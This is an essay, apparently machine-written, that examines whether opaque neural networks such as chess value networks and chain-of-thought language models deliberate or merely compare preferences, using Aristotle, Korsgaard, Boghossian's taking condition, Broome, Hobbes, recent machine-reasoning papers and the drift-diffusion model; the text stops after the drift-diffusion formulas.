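# Whether opaque learned systems deliberate or only compare preferences

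## The question and the terms it uses

Deliberation is the process of deciding what to do when several options are open. Philosophers study it as part of practical reason. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe it as weighing the considerations for and against the alternatives, from the standpoint of someone who has to act. Neural networks also pick one option from several, and some computer scientists call this deliberation. Others say that such a system only compares the options and takes whichever ranks highest. The disagreement is partly about the machines and partly about what "deliberation" means.

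Suppose a trained network receives a chess position with three legal moves. It estimates their chances of winning as 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31, and the program plays the move scored 0.62. The network's builders can print every number inside it but cannot explain how the scores arise. The question is whether the system deliberated or only compared preferences.

### What happens when the network picks a move

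Real systems come close to this. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in the games' positions. They then trained networks to reproduce these roughly 15 billion estimates. The largest network has about 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

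A network of this sort is a *learned system*, meaning its behaviour comes from parameters fitted in training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The Blog of the APA's *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020) argues that the main operating logic of a deep-learning system is not in its program code. The code contains instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but nothing about forks or pins.

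Each of the three scores is a *value estimate*, a number that a system assigns to an option as a forecast of how well it will turn out. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted its figures with a standard formula:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

Inverting the formula converts the invented scores into pawns ahead or behind, a measure chess players would recognise. A score of 0.62 means being about one and a third pawns ahead, 0.58 means a little under one pawn ahead, and 0.31 means somewhat more than two pawns behind. In the real system, each score is an average. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins, the network assigns each bin a probability, and the score is the mean of that distribution.

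A number attached to a move can be the probability of choosing it rather than an estimate of its value. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examine a position in which the network Leela Chess Zero gives three candidate moves probabilities of 35.8%, 28.8% and 26.1%. The probabilities for all legal moves add up to 100%. The invented scores are separate forecasts, so their total of 1.51 is not an error.

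To get a score, the program runs the network once. It feeds in the position and one candidate move, coded as numbers; a first layer of arithmetic transforms them and hands the result to the next layer, and so on up to the output. One such run is a *forward pass*. The designers fix the number of layers beforehand (sixteen in the largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained), so an obvious recapture gets as many as a difficult endgame. In a system built like theirs, scoring three moves takes three passes, and no pass has access to the result of another. The comparison lies outside the network, in a line of ordinary code:

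chosen move = the legal move *a* with the largest Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the position and Q(*s*, *a*) is the score of move *a* in that position. Anyone can see what this line does, but Q itself is obscure.

Stockfish obtains its estimates by *look-ahead search*, working out what would follow from several moves and the replies to them before it chooses. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on the results of such a search but built no search into it. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in its training data, so it cannot just have stored the answers. Its layers compute something that generalises to new positions, and experiments are needed to find out whether that computation resembles a search.

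Because the system scores each position afresh, with no record of its earlier moves, it may alternate between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to finish off a game in which its position was overwhelming. In one game against a human, a smaller version of the network had one move that forced checkmate in three and another that forced it in five. Both fell into the top bin, and the network played the slower one.

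A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as an agent's attitude, a subjective comparative evaluation. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, also lists a thinner use, in which Jill prefers soup to salad if she picks the soup when she knows she can have either. A forecast alone does not determine a ranking in this thinner sense, because a program meant to let beginners win could contain the same network and play the move scored 0.31. The ranking comes from the rule that picks the largest number. In this report, *preference comparison* means choosing in that way, by checking which option ranks or scores higher, with no further step.

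### What a chain of thought adds

The chess network runs three passes, and then the program moves. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can run many more passes before it gives an answer. It takes in text and outputs one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the whole. When the model answers at once, the first token of its answer comes from a single forward pass. When it writes intermediate steps first, that text is its *chain of thought*, and each token of it adds a pass that can draw on what the earlier passes produced. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes writing T tokens as sending the input through T passes in succession, compared with one pass for a model without a chain.

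The number of passes matters because information within a pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only as a token that the model generates and then takes as input. A longer input adds more parallel computation but does not add layers.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate upper bounds on how many steps a network can compute in sequence without producing a readable token. Each step is an elementary operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that must wait for the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model in the table and 11,662 for the largest. These bounds leave room for a good deal of computation before a word appears, but a chain of a thousand tokens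 allows much more because it links a thousand passes through the network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more generally that the depth of the network limits the number of serial steps when there is no chain, and that with T intermediate tokens the number can rise to T.

This limit may affect planning, among other tasks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, low-depth circuits cannot solve certain planning problems. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

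Given the invented position, a language model might write that the first move loses a knight to a queen check, that the second avoids the check, and that the third loses a rook, and only then name the second move. This looks much more like deliberation than three bare scores do. Testing is again needed to determine whether the written text produces the decision or accompanies one that the network reached by other means.

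### Process, knowledge and the word

"Did it deliberate?" runs together three questions that call for different kinds of answer.

One question is what process turns the chess position into the score of 0.62. The answer does not depend on whether anybody finds it out. The layers might compute likely continuations of the game. They might instead respond to thousands of patterns common in good positions, or do some mixture of the two for which chess players have no name.

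How much people can know about the process is a separate question, and the answer depends on the instruments available. A process is *opaque* when people cannot survey or understand its relevant steps, and there is more than one kind of opacity. Lin and colleagues call the computation inside present-day networks of this type largely opaque, and then trace part of it. In the position with the three percentages, White can give checkmate in one move, but Leela Chess Zero ranks that move second. They trace the near-tie to an overestimate of one pawn's defensive role. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines the more basic question of where in a chess network the computation happens, and reports no known precedent for its method in work on that question. Findings like these can make a network less opaque without changing any of its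 parameters.

Two papers use the word "deliberate" differently. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which tests how well language models sort legal and other requirements, describes models "trained to deliberate before answering" and calls the text they write a deliberation trace. In that usage, to deliberate is to produce a chain of thought. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that models which write out their reasoning deliberate. It classes what they do as statistical selection, because they pick among alternatives by likelihood or an outside scoring procedure and do not recognise reasons as reasons. Both papers discuss models that write text before giving an answer, but they disagree about what must be true of that process for it to count as deliberation.

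A complete trace of how the network produced 0.62 would not settle the whole dispute, because two people could read the same trace and still disagree about what "deliberation" means. People who agree on a definition, such as one that requires working out consequences, might still not know whether the network meets it. People also disagree about whether ignorance of the process should affect how the network is described.

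The word "only" in "only compares preferences" is ambiguous. It can mean that the process involves nothing beyond a comparison, or that a comparison is too little to count as deliberation. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call a doubter who relies on phrases of this form the "Just an X" sceptic, and they treat this scepticism as a problem of method in the philosophy of AI.

"Deliberation" also has a collective sense, as when juries deliberate over a verdict or parliaments over a bill. Green, Kingzette and Neblo define political deliberation broadly as the exchange of politically relevant justifications. Machines can take part in something similar. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had three small language models from different companies discuss questions before answering, and found that discussion improved their collective judgement more than pooling their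 separate answers did. The question here, as in the chess case, is about what happens inside a single system. An exchange between several speakers may not settle that, since a jury can argue openly while it remains unclear what went on in any one juror's head.

### Four views of what deliberation requires

Some philosophers hold that deliberation requires reasoning from reasons. Here a *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an option, and *reasoning* is drawing a conclusion from contents that are meant to support it. On this view, a system that accurately ranks the three moves is deliberating only if it uses something about the position as a reason to play one of them.

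On an opposing view, deliberation is itself a comparison of preferences, in which inclinations towards and away from the options compete until one prevails. A system that compares preferences would then be deliberating, although the network's scores may not be preferences.

Others define deliberation as generating alternatives and testing them before acting. By this definition, whether a system deliberates depends on what it does with the alternatives, and stricter versions require it to predict the result of each one.

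On the last view, it is correct to say that a system deliberates if saying so lets people predict its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. The evidence is how the program plays over many games, which people can observe without examining the network's internals.

The views differ most over whether deliberation requires a particular inner process. On the view based on prediction, the pattern of behaviour is enough to decide whether a system deliberates. The other three views require an inner process but disagree about which one. Defenders of reasons and defenders of preferences dispute whether deliberation can consist entirely of comparison, or whether the comparison must respond to something that would justify its result. Those who look for tested alternatives can set justification aside, because they ask whether the options were real candidates in the computation and how the system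 evaluated them. The missing account of how 0.62 arose is therefore a serious gap on some of these views and a minor one on others.

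## The view that deliberation requires reasoning from reasons

In Book III, chapter 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people deliberate about what promotes their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, takes healing as his end and asks how to achieve it. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks what would make it possible, and what would make that possible in turn, until he arrives at something he can do now. If a step proves impossible, for example because it requires money he cannot raise, he gives up. Aristotle compares this to how a geometer analyses a figure, working back to the first step in constructing it.

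The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that deliberation is about means. It notes that philosophers often count part of an end as a means to it, as playing one measure is a means to playing a sonata. In chess, winning the queen is a means because it helps cause a victory, and the checkmating move is a means because it constitutes the victory.

The three-move program fits Aristotle's account in two respects. Its builders fixed its goal, and it cannot ask whether to win, just as the doctor does not ask whether to heal. It also compares scores, much as the doctor looks for the best of several ways to heal. But the program does not display a chain of reasoning that runs back from the end to the first step. A human player might see that she wins if her rook reaches the seventh rank, that the rook can get there if the c-file is open, and that she can open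 the c-file now by exchanging pawns. The network's output of 0.62 does not show what the win depends on. Whether the program deliberates in Aristotle's sense remains open until someone finds out what the network's layers compute.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, adds that a deliberator must be able to question her own inclinations. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she describes stepping back from a powerful impulse, which then no longer settles what she will do because she can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. She thinks other animals cannot ask this because their attention is on the world and not on their own mental states.

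In the chess program, the highest score takes the place of the strongest impulse, and the program acts on it at once. No step evaluates whether a score of 0.62 counts in favour of playing the move. The same network would work equally well in the program that lets beginners win. This is the strongest argument that scoring options is not deliberating, because the scores explain which move the program plays without being its reasons for playing it.

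The encyclopedia entry separates the question of what would make an agent's attitudes and actions fit together from the question of what she has reason to do, or ought to do. A person characteristically asks the second question when she deliberates. Suppose someone wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Mixing a drink from the bottle fits her desire and her belief. But on theories that tie reasons to the actual circumstances, she has no reason to mix it, and she would be glad to be told so. The rule "play the largest number" guarantees that the program's moves fit its scores, but following the rule does not involve considering what there is reason to do.

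Korsgaard's requirement concerns what reflective creatures are able to do, so it is less strict than it can seem. People rarely step back from an impulse in a fast game or at a supermarket shelf, but a player who moves on impulse could still have questioned it. The chess program as described has no such ability. A language model can at least write the words "is that a good reason?", but it matters whether writing them affects the choice, which experiments on chains of thought could test.

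### The taking condition

Whether the network reasons from reasons depends on what reasoning is. Philosophers have mostly addressed this question for beliefs. The definition they most often adopt or attack comes from Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), which explicitly leaves practical reasoning aside. Boghossian imagines waking up and recalling that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. He asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought after another.

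Reasoning requires more than earlier thoughts causing a later one. Boghossian borrows a case from Alvin Plantinga in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee at the sight of her, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees her helps to explain his belief about the shirt, yet he did not infer one from the other. The causal route in this case is roundabout, but requiring a direct route would not fix the definition, as Boghossian's own example shows. A habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", and this regularly and directly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, though he does not infer the second thought from the first.

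Boghossian's diagnosis is that the depressive does not take the one thought to support the other. Under Boghossian's *taking condition*, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because she takes them to. The condition allows for bad reasoning, since the premises need not be true or actually support the conclusion.

Boghossian gives two more reasons to accept this condition. A mathematician would be troubled to learn that one of her inferences was strong but not deductively valid, while a scientist might not mind, because they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible to make. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms, the basic assumptions of arithmetic, but nobody can just infer it from them, because without a proof an ordinary person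 cannot see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

To apply the condition to chess, we need a version for practical inference. Boghossian's later paper *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) describes practical inference as reasoning with intentions and beliefs. For example, someone intends to go to Paris, believes that if she goes she will buy a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one. By analogy, a chess player reasons to a move if she takes some fact about the position to support playing it, and plays it because of that.

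The network may meet part of this condition. The activity in its layers could carry information for it to reason from, such as "the black king has no escape square". But as far as anyone can tell from the scores and the code, the network does not take such a fact to support a move. A score of 0.62 rates the move without connecting it to the facts in its favour. The line of code that picks the largest number does treat the scores as decisive, but it was the programmer who took them to support the choice when she wrote the line. If the network does not take anything to support a move, it cannot play the move on that basis, so the second half of the condition fails too. Researchers could overturn this conclusion by finding an internal state that registers support, as distinct from value, and showing by intervening on that state that the choice depends on it.

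Suppose the chess network works by patterns, so that a rook on an open file simply raises the score. This resembles the depressive's habit, with the large difference that training strengthened the link because positions with the pattern tended to be better. The association therefore tracks a real relation of support. A defender of the taking condition will answer that tracking support is not the same as taking something to be supported. They can point to the theorem example, where a mechanism that reliably jumped from the axioms to their remote consequences would always be correct but still would not be inferring.

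Boghossian allows an exception for extraordinary people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more truths about numbers obvious than the rest of us do. The exception applies to Ramanujan because he could see the support for those truths directly. A grandmaster-level chess network also has a high rate of correct answers, but that does not establish that it does anything comparable.

Boghossian himself considers machines in the 2018 paper and quickly excludes them. He proposes that the notion of inference that matters in the theory of knowledge has three features. The thinker makes the premises her basis for believing the conclusion, her belief then rests on good or bad reasons, and she is responsible for having reasoned well or badly. We may call a person's digestion good or bad, but we do not hold her responsible for it, at least not directly. Machine "inferences" do not qualify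 because we do not hold machines responsible either; at most we blame their designers, builders or users.

This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to networks. It rests on the practice of holding people responsible, which could change, and Boghossian says that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. He also grants that what people call inference in animals, visual systems and machines may well be a transition that is sensitive to content and has the right functional role. A reader can accept all this and still ask why responsibility should determine whether a network deliberates.

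Boghossian's remarks on quick inference bear more directly on opaque systems. In such an inference, someone thinks the premise, finds himself thinking the conclusion, and can report nothing in between. Boghossian asks what would distinguish this "black-box process" from a mere association. He answers that in real inferences the person tacitly takes the premise to support the conclusion, and this state guides him without being conscious. His example is an iPhone user who learned the steps for unlocking the phone and now performs them while thinking about something else. If the phone fails to respond, she tries to recall the rule and checks whether she followed it.

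Defenders of machine deliberation can appeal to tacit guidance, since nobody can rule out a tacit state just by looking at an output. One possible test for such a state is whether it affects what the system does when things go wrong. The chess system in the example scores each position with no record of its earlier moves, so during a game it cannot notice that a pattern misled it and go back to the rule behind the pattern.

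### Following a rule

John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) gives a rival definition, on which a person reasons when she operates on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. Suppose a player intends to win and believes that she will win only if she protects her king. The contents of these attitudes are "I shall win" and "I shall win only if I protect my king". By following a rule, she moves from them to a new intention with the content "I shall protect my king". She does not need a belief about her own attitudes, such as the belief that they justify the new intention.

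Whether a system reasons then depends on what it takes to follow a rule. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without following it. According to Broome, someone who follows a rule manifests a disposition to behave in a certain way and for this to seem right to her, relative to the rule. This sense of rightness need not be a considered belief, but it must be open to correction, so that she could check the step and come to see it as a mistake.

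The chess program does better here than under the taking condition. Its last line maps contents of a sort ("this move scores 0.62, that one 0.58") to a choice by a rule that applies to any moves. If the layers represent features of the position, the network also operates on contents when it computes the scores. But the evidence shows at most that the program operates on contents and conforms to a rule. The last line of code has no impression that anything is right, and it has no way to check itself. The view also requires the numbers to be contents of the program's *attitudes*, its beliefs and intentions, and it is far from clear that the program has any.

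Boghossian and Broome differ on what the program lacks. Boghossian requires the reasoner to register that the premises support the conclusion, while Broome requires her to be guided by a rule in a way that could strike her as wrong. Adding a module that wrote "because this move scores highest" after each choice would satisfy neither.

### Carroll's Tortoise

The taking condition has a difficulty that goes back to a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B), but he does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise accepts C as another premise and still does not accept Z. He would first need to grant that if A, B *and* C are true, Z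 must be true, and each premise added this way requires another, without end.

Boghossian's view faces a regress because taking the premises to support the conclusion looks very much like accepting C. If C is one more premise, the reasoner must then take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on, so she never reaches the conclusion. In 2012 Boghossian considered treating C as a background belief instead. He objected that a premise differs from a background belief because the conclusion rests on the premise, and this relation is what a theory of inference has to explain. In chess, a player caught in the regress would go from "my king is exposed" to "that supports castling" to "those two facts together support castling", without ever deciding to castle.

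By 2018 Boghossian thought he could answer the difficulty. He splits it into how a thinker comes to take her premises to support her conclusion, and how this taking state then leads her to the conclusion. If she had to infer that her premises support her conclusion, that inference would need a taking state of its own. Boghossian replies that in basic cases she does not infer it, but has a vivid intellectual impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true as well. To explain how the state leads to the conclusion, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. This general, conditional intention controls her strokes without her having to infer anything from it.

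The tennis reply may well stop the regress, but it makes the human case more like the machine's. A line of code can also fairly be described as a standing conditional that controls behaviour without any inference. Boghossian has to explain why the player's intention controls her strokes *rationally* while "play the move with the largest score" merely controls the program. He can say that the intention is hers, that she adopted it for a purpose, and that she could drop it mid-rally. But that answer relies on agency, as Korsgaard's argument does, rather than on the structure of the inference.

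Others, including Wright (2012) in his comment on Boghossian's paper, would drop the condition. Wright argues by comparing inference with rational action. A person who opens her umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason, and it would be odd to insist that she must also judge that the rain supports opening it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* proposes that inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between representations that belong to the person rather than to one of her subsystems. On this proposal, the tennis player whom Boghossian uses as an example of control without inference may in fact be inferring.

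In *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, Hlobil (2014) argues that the taking condition seems plausible because it apparently explains why there is something absurd about thinking "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The absurdity resembles Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting "it is raining but I don't believe it". Hlobil argues that a theory of inference should explain why the first thought is absurd, and that Boghossian's, Wright's and Broome's theories all fail to do so.

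Without the taking condition, the most precise objection to the network no longer applies. If reasoning requires only the right causal dependence between representations, the path from position to score might qualify. It is still disputed whether any representation in the network belongs to the system as a whole, as a belief belongs to a person. The program's final scores are the best candidates because they govern what it does. A pattern detector in the fourth layer seems more like a part of someone's visual system.

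### Deliberating about whether to deliberate

"Deliberation and Acting for Reasons" (2012), by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, presents the other regress, against the idea that people respond to reasons *by* deliberating. People often deliberate for reasons. A chess player stops to think because the position is critical, and she examines the queen check first because it is the most forcing move. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would first have to deliberate about whether to stop and think, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on, so she could never begin. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that people must be able to respond to reasons without deliberating, and that deliberation is a tool for improving an ability they already have.

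This argument refutes the claim that responding to reasons requires deliberation. It does not count against the converse, that deliberation requires reasoning from reasons. A defender of the converse can agree that a grandmaster playing a one-minute game responds to reasons without deliberating, and that she also does so when she decides to slow down and think. Korsgaard can agree as well, provided that she requires only that an agent be able to step back, not that the agent do so before every step.

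Yet the argument does mean that the defender can no longer conclude that a network did not respond to reasons just because it did not deliberate. This leaves room for a position between the two descriptions in this report's title, on which a network's single pass is like the grandmaster's instant move. It is not deliberation, but if it is anything more than association, it is responsive to considerations.

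The regress also has a parallel in language models that write before answering. A single forward pass produces each token of a chain of thought, so the step from one token to the next is unwritten, however long the chain. If a single pass could never respond to a reason, it is hard to see how a thousand in a row could, unless the responsiveness belongs to the chain as a whole. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, people's explicit deliberation also rests on transitions they did not deliberate about, so an objection to language models on this ground alone would apply to people too.

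### Reasoning zombies and simulated reasoning

Computer scientists and philosophers of technology have recently taken up the same dispute. In *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) criticize researchers for claiming to measure reasoning in language models without defining it. They describe a *reasoning zombie* as a system that behaves on the surface like a reasoner but lacks a valid internal reasoning mechanism. The term is adapted from the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. They say that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, though a perfect one, indistinguishable from a reasoner in all circumstances, remains theoretical.

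Their definition of reasoning is close to Broome's with the psychology removed. They cite him as a predecessor and object that phrases like "the contents of your attitudes" are hard to measure and too closely fitted to human minds. In their version a reasoner has, at each step *t*, a set of beliefs *B*, the evidence *E* that it has received, and a set of rules *R*. It updates its beliefs by applying one of the rules:

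*B*(*t*+1) = *r*(*B*(*t*), *E*(*t*+1)), where *r* is a rule in *R*(*t*)

*What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026) defines a step as *valid* if and only if it arises from applying a rule, and the system must apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A step is *sound* if it is valid and its beliefs, evidence and rules are also true by some outside standard. Programmers may write the rules or the system may learn them from data, and a rule can be anything from a theorem to a decision boundary. Lawrence and Maasch presented the work at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July under a new title, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*.

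The three-move program easily meets this requirement. Its evidence is the position and the legal moves. It applies one rule, the learned function Q, three times to obtain the scores, then applies another rule, which is to pick the move with the largest score. The computer applies both rules exactly, so the process counts as valid reasoning. A bad estimate would make the reasoning unsound but not invalid.

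Opaque learned systems satisfy Lawrence and Maasch's definition too easily, as does nearly everything else. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a program that answers "4" to every question satisfies it vacuously. They also count a simple predictor that chooses each next word from word-pair frequencies. On their account, how a system selects its rules does not affect validity, and it may select them at random. Here they disagree completely with Boghossian, who holds that a conclusion drawn for no reason is not an inference.

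The definition is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as a zombie. Every neural network computes its own function, and rules for handling chance can cover any random sampling, so one has to say which rules the system was supposed to apply. Suppose a model writes "if the rook moves, the queen falls; the rook moves; so the queen falls", but arrives at the last clause because queens often fall in such sentences. It has exactly applied a rule about word frequencies but not the rule of logic that its text displays, so it is a zombie relative to the rule of logic. The checklist at the end of Lawrence and Maasch's paper supports this reading. In it, they tell researchers to define the rules for their own domain and to show that a system does something nontrivial, beyond standard machine-learning inference. They do not try to settle whether current reasoning models pass.

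Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend nearly the opposite position in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that this can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models imitate a person thinking aloud by writing steps, testing them, and continuing from what they have written, sometimes correcting themselves. Kempt and Lavie compare this to how children learn to reason, by copying people who do it well, and to the many adults who use a heuristic successfully without understanding why it works. They see no reason to require understanding of a machine if it is optional in these cases.

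They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that the models lack common sense and contact with the world. They also call the models' ways of reasoning fundamentally different from human reasoning.

The comparison with children is the weakest part of the argument, because how someone acquires an ability does not settle what the ability consists in. A child may begin by repeating "so" in the right places and later come to see what follows from what, and Boghossian would say that she began to reason at the second stage. Their definition also depends on the phrase "one's own intellectual capacity", which keeps a pocket calculator that solves a new multiplication from counting as reasoning but assumes part of what is in dispute. Their stronger point is that if quick, unreflective human judgments count as reasoning, a critic must name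 the feature that those judgments have and the model lacks. Boghossian names tacit taking, which is hard to verify in people too.

Kempt and Lavie should accept a perfect reasoning zombie as a reasoner, while Lawrence and Maasch would object that correct answers are a product and reasoning is a process. Their verdicts on the bare chess network are reversed. The network fully satisfies Lawrence and Maasch's definition, but it does not simulate reasoning in Kempt and Lavie's sense, because it does not imitate thinking aloud or learn from its own output during a game.

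### Less demanding accounts

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey moderate definitions of reasoning, which fall between those that admit almost any program and those that exclude all present ones. They point out that if reasoning requires beliefs and intentions, as some demanding accounts hold, then anyone who denies that language models have them must also deny that the models reason, whatever they can do. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists find these accounts over-intellectualised because they exclude much unconscious and animal reasoning. The alternative is to look for a kind of computation that is more than association.

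Nicholas Shea proposes classifying computations by whether they depend on their particular subject matter. A network that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" has a disposition tied to those words, whereas the rule "if P then Q; P; so Q" works the same way for any P and Q. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require that the representations have parts combined like words in a sentence, and that the rule be a logical one that preserves truth. Buckner has defended a much less demanding view, on which an animal can reason by judging similarity across rich, map-like representations, without sentences or formal logic.

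The chess network's place on this scale depends on what its layers do. If a particular arrangement of pieces simply raises the score, the network's processing is tied to content in Shea's sense. If the network has a general procedure for working out which squares a piece attacks after it moves, and the procedure works for any piece anywhere on the board, some of its processing is content-independent. The network has a fair chance of meeting Buckner's lower bound, since a network trained on evaluations would probably learn something close to judging positions by their similarity to good ones. It would be surprising if it used sentence-like representations and logical rules.

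Experiments show that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn procedures that don't depend on content. Millière and Buckner describe how Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one to trace variables through short programs, such as "a is 5, b is a, what is b?". The network first used shallow shortcuts, then developed a mechanism that followed chains of assignments whatever the names and values were. Interventions on its internal activity indicated that its answers depended on that mechanism. In models trained on ordinary text, procedures are less cleanly separated from content. One study in the survey found a general circuit for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world could override it when the logical conclusion was false.

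People have that failing too. They more readily accept an invalid syllogism when they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner report that language models show much the same bias. Models that solve advanced competition problems can also fail on small variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Critics infer that the models interpolate between memorised examples. That inference is sound only if it also accounts for human errors, so these lapses show more clearly that a model is unreliable than that it doesn't reason at all.

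Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in language models tenuous on accounts that require personal attitudes and endorsement. On accounts that require structured transitions between representations, they find increasingly suggestive evidence that such networks can meet the standard in principle, if not always in practice. More evidence of the same kind will not reconcile the two verdicts. A complete map of a content-independent procedure in the chess network would satisfy Shea, but Boghossian could still ask whether the network takes anything to support the move it plays.

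## The view that deliberation is itself a comparison of preferences

Thomas Hobbes would have rejected the contrast between deliberating and comparing preferences. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes someone who is considering an action and feels appetite and aversion, hope and fear, by turns. He defines deliberation as the whole series of these passions, lasting until the person either acts or thinks the action impossible. The will, for him, is the last appetite or aversion before the action, and no further faculty judges between the passions.

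Hobbes accepted that beasts deliberate too, because their appetites and aversions also alternate. In his dispute with John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, he gave the example of a horse that backs away from a strange figure on the road and then comes forward again to avoid the spur. He thought a man who deliberates does the same, moving towards an action in hope and back from it in fear.

Bramhall replied that this leaves out reason. He granted that beasts, small children and madmen act spontaneously, meaning that they follow their own appetites without being forced. But he held that deliberating means using reason to examine whether an action serves an end, which they cannot do. On his view, the horse hesitates without deliberating. A pair of scales also wavers before it settles, so Hobbes needs to explain how the horse differs from the scales.

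Hobbes thinks that the passions in deliberation come from foreseeing good and bad consequences. Whoever can foresee consequences furthest ahead, by experience or by reason, deliberates best. Reason therefore supplies the forecasts that the appetites respond to, but it does not make the choice. Hobbes also argued that the scholastic philosophers were wrong to define the will as rational appetite, because then no voluntary act could be against reason, and people obviously do act voluntarily against reason. That argument works against anyone who makes *good* reasoning part of deliberation, but not against Boghossian, whose taking condition allows for bad reasoning.

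Hobbes's account of deliberation does not clearly cover the chess program with its three scores. The scores are forecasts of the kind he thought reason supplies, and the program picks the move with the highest one. But Hobbes described inclinations that alternate, and the program scores each move once, in isolation, in an order that makes no difference. Anyone who cites Hobbes to call this deliberation has to keep his idea that inclinations compete and drop his idea that they follow one another.

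### What a preference already contains

Jill, who picks soup over salad, has a preference in the thin sense. Hausman thinks economists need a richer notion. He defines a preference as a *total comparative evaluation*, a ranking of options by everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Under this definition, Jill's preference for soup reflects the taste, the price, her doctor's advice about salt and her promise to try her friend's recipe.

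A preference of this kind results from weighing, so it cannot replace weighing. While Jill is still wondering how much the salt matters, she has no total evaluation to consult. Saying that she "only compared her preferences" would describe just the end of her deliberation.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, uses expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, as a procedure for making decisions. For each option, the person lists the possible outcomes, judges how good and how likely each one is, multiplies the two numbers, and adds up the products. In his example, someone considering a shellfish restaurant in a new city learns that roughly 3% of people are allergic. If we suppose that a good meal is worth 10 and an allergic reaction −100, the restaurant is worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. A dull but safe place worth 7 would rank higher. Comparing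 6.7 with 7 is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in obtaining the numbers, which has to happen before the options can be ranked.

The view that deliberation is a comparison of preferences depends on what "preferences" means. If preferences are patterns of choice, the view explains nothing, because deliberation is supposed to produce those choices. If they are total evaluations, the view describes only the last and easiest step of deliberation. The view is most plausible if preferences are *partial* evaluations, such as liking a food's taste or fearing its salt, which compete until a total evaluation emerges. Partial evaluations are close to Hobbes's appetites and aversions.

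### How long a close choice takes

Psychologists have a mathematical model of such a competition. Roger Ratcliff proposed the *drift-diffusion model* in 1978 as a theory of how people retrieve memories, and others later applied it to choices between goods. Suppose a marker starts at zero, halfway between a bound at +*a* and a bound at −*a*. At each instant it moves by a steady amount, the drift *v*, plus a random amount whose size depends on the noise σ. The drift is proportional to the difference in value between the options. The person chooses option A when the marker reaches +*a* and option B when it reaches −*a*. If A is the better option, the chance of choosing it and the average time to decide are:

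P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*/σ²))

mean time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*va*/σ²)

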